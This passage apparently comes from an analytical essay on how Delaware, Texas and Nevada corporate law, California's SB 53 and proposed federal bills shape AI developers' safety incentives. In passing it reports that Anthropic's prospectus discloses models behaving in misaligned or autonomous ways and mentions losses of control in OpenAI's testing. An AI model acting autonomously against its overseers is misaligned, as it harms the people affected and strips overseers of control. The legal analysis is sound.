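A shareholder who accused Anthropic's directors of overpaying the founders would be bringing an ordinary derivative suit. In Delaware the shareholder would need only one share, but in Texas they could need 3% of the company's stock, worth $45 billion. To accuse the directors of failing to weigh the public benefit, the shareholder would need $2 million of stock in Delaware, and Texas's benefit statute follows Delaware's. But shareholders usually bring that claim as a derivative suit too, so a Texas company could argue that its 3% minimum also applies.

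Few shareholders could reach 3% alone. Each founder owns 1.3% of the company (240 million shares, worth about $20 billion), so even Dario and Daniela Amodei together would fall short. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Both could qualify if non-voting shares count, but they do a lot of business with Anthropic and might not want to sue its directors. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds about 5%, according to Lichtenberg. Large index funds may eventually own more than 3%, but they seldom bring derivative suits.

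Anthropic's board could decline to adopt the limit, and the trust could choose directors who would keep the courts open to small shareholders.

Texas also lets private companies with at least 500 shareholders adopt the limit, according to Sautter and Baheti. At OpenAI's earlier valuation of $852 billion, a 3% stake would be worth about $25.6 billion. While OpenAI Group is unlisted, Delaware already requires a stake of about $17 billion to sue over the company's public benefit, so a listing would help small shareholders enforce that benefit more than staying in Delaware would.

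Even in Delaware, a shareholder who owns enough stock to bring a derivative suit must first ask the board to sue, or show that at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially. Under a 2021 Delaware decision, a director is not impartial if they benefited personally from the alleged wrong, are likely to be liable for it, or depend on someone who benefited or is likely to be liable. Anthropic has seven board seats, so in a suit against the founders the plaintiff would have to disqualify four directors. The trust elects four, and if those directors are independent of the founders, the suit will probably fail at this stage.

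Texas requires every shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf to first ask the board to act, however compromised the directors are. The shareholder must then wait for a reply or for 90 days to pass. This requirement would matter more at a company whose founder picks the whole board than at Anthropic.

### Directors' duty to oversee safety

When an AI developer causes a disaster, its directors may never have made a decision that a shareholder could challenge, and may not have known what was happening. Delaware's duty of oversight covers that situation.

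The duty comes from a 1996 Court of Chancery opinion involving Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after a federal investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients. Directors breach the duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. A breach requires bad faith, not just carelessness, so a charter clause cannot excuse it.

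In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let an oversight claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries. Three people had died in 2015 after listeria contaminated the company's ice cream. Blue Bell made nothing else, so the court treated food safety as "mission critical". The board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject and no rule requiring managers to pass on warnings. Managers had dealt with food safety inspectors, but the court held that this did not replace monitoring by the board. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

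The argument for applying these cases to AI is that a company that sells access to AI models depends on their safety much as Blue Bell depended on clean ice cream. Vonk notes that the first risk listed in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have behaved in unintended, misaligned or autonomous ways, and may do so again. After publishing that, its directors could hardly say they had no reason to watch for such behaviour.

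Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members, according to Reuters, are the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. A plaintiff would therefore struggle to show that the board had made no effort at all, and would need evidence that the directors received warnings and consciously ignored them. OpenAI's shareholders would face the same problem over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's directors would be liable only if they knew enough about earlier losses of control in testing and chose not to respond.

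Delaware's courts are also much more willing to enforce oversight of legal compliance than of business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, reasoning that misjudging a risk differs from ignoring unlawful conduct. If an AI developer's directors knowingly approved a dangerous but lawful release, a court might well treat it as a business decision. Safety legislation can therefore strengthen shareholders' claims as well as regulators'. Once a statute requires a developer to report an incident, for example, directors who knowingly let the company conceal it are much more exposed to liability.

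People injured by the product would get none of the damages, but the threat of personal liability gives directors a reason to ask about safety before anything goes wrong.

The SMU initiative finds no clear equivalent of this duty in Texas or Nevada statutes, and considers it an open question whether shareholders could sue for a breach of it there. Nevada's standard for damages would be hardest to meet in a case like Blue Bell's, where the directors had no monitoring system and could say they did not know of the danger. Directors who read a warning and knowingly let the company break the law would be easier to hold liable. Texas's statutory presumption of good faith is also hard to overcome, because the plaintiff must plead specific facts.

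The Blue Bell plaintiff used board minutes to show how little the directors had discussed food safety. If a Texas company refused to hand over its minutes, a shareholder might be unable to find the specific facts needed for such a lawsuit.

### What would stay the same

Tort, nuisance and consumer law would still apply to either company, as would California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), known as SB 53. The act covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Because it defines a developer by what it trains, a Texas charter would not exempt a company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people face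 an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the larger developers.

Federal securities law would still require both companies to tell investors the truth, but a move could affect how investors enforce that law. In September 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped objecting to companies that force shareholders to arbitrate federal securities claims. Delaware in effect bans this practice. Hoggatt and colleagues note that Texas and Nevada have no comparable ban, so a company that moved there could try to keep investors' fraud claims out of public courts.

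California could also try to apply some of its own corporate law through section 2115. Anthropic, as a listed company, would be exempt. OpenAI Group might meet the section's tests while it is unlisted, but data centres in other states and customers abroad make that harder, because the business test counts property, payroll and sales. If the section did apply, it would give shareholders California's rights to inspect records, among other things, which would restore some of what they might lose by a move to Texas.

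Texas and Nevada courts would have much the same reasons as Delaware's to refuse to apply the section, though a California court might disagree. California's leverage over OpenAI comes much more from SB 53, consumer law and its power over charities, none of which depends on whether the section applies.

### Harm that share prices leave out

Cary and Winter disagreed about whether competition between states protects shareholders, but we can't infer from either answer whether it protects people AI might harm.

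In the earlier example, a developer could delay a model for three months to fix a safety problem, at a cost of $500 million. Suppose the delay would remove a 1% chance of an accident that would cost other people $100 billion. The developer would have to pay only $10 billion of that, because many victims could not prove what had caused their losses.

| | Calculation | Expected benefit of delay |
|---|---|---|
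| People outside the company | 1% × $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Shareholders | 1% × $10 billion | $100 million |

The delay is worth far more to the public than it costs, even before counting the benefit to shareholders, but it leaves shareholders $400 million worse off. If a state changed its law so that directors had to follow shareholders' interests more closely, directors would be more likely to release the model, and share prices would rise. In an event study, that rise would count as evidence of a race to the top.

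Laws that protect managers from shareholders could produce a better result in this case. Directors in Nevada could accept the $400 million loss with little fear of a lawsuit. Anthropic's design relies on the same idea. But this protection lets directors consider the public without giving them a reason to, so they could also release the model for the sake of their own reputations or bonuses.

Some investors do have a reason to care about harm outside the company. A pension fund that owns shares in the whole stock market would bear part of an accident's cost through its other holdings. If $60 billion of the $100 billion fell on other listed companies, the delay would save such investors $700 million in expected losses, more than its $500 million cost. But the developer's share price would not reflect most of that saving, and at Anthropic these investors would be outvoted.

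Romano and Will would reply that corporate law is the wrong way to address this problem. Safety law can set the same requirements for every developer, give a public agency the power to enforce them, and compensate people who own no shares. Directors of a public benefit corporation, by contrast, decide how much weight to give the public's interests. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

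Their reply is right that safety law should be the main tool, but it assumes that legislators have already passed adequate safety law. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and follow them, and a $1 million penalty is small next to a $500 million delay. Until stronger law exists, much depends on who runs these companies and what those people want. They also decide how the companies lobby on safety law. Corporate law therefore matters to the public mainly because it affects who makes these decisions, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's charters currently affect that more than the differences between Delaware, Texas and Nevada do.

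### Federal standards then and now

In response to charter competition, Cary proposed federal minimum standards that companies could not escape by moving. Members of Congress have now proposed something similar for AI safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by Transformer, a news site about AI, describes three major proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

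Cary's proposal and the AI proposals both set national minimum standards and let states go further. But Cary wanted to regulate how directors and controllers treat shareholders, while the AI proposals regulate what developers build and release. The AI proposals would therefore not help a shareholder whom Texas's 3% limit kept out of court. Someone injured by a model would get no help from Cary's standards, or from Bebchuk's optional federal charter, because it lets shareholders choose which law applies.

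Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so a regulator could insist on the $500 million delay whatever it cost shareholders. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but sets no binding federal safety standards, so a delay would depend more on how officials used their discretion.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If this liability made the company pay the full $100 billion, the delay would save it an expected $1 billion, and directors who cared only about shareholders would choose to wait. Liability would work less well for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares. The draft would also place government evaluators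 inside AI companies, a measure that does not depend on whether a company could pay for a disaster. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.
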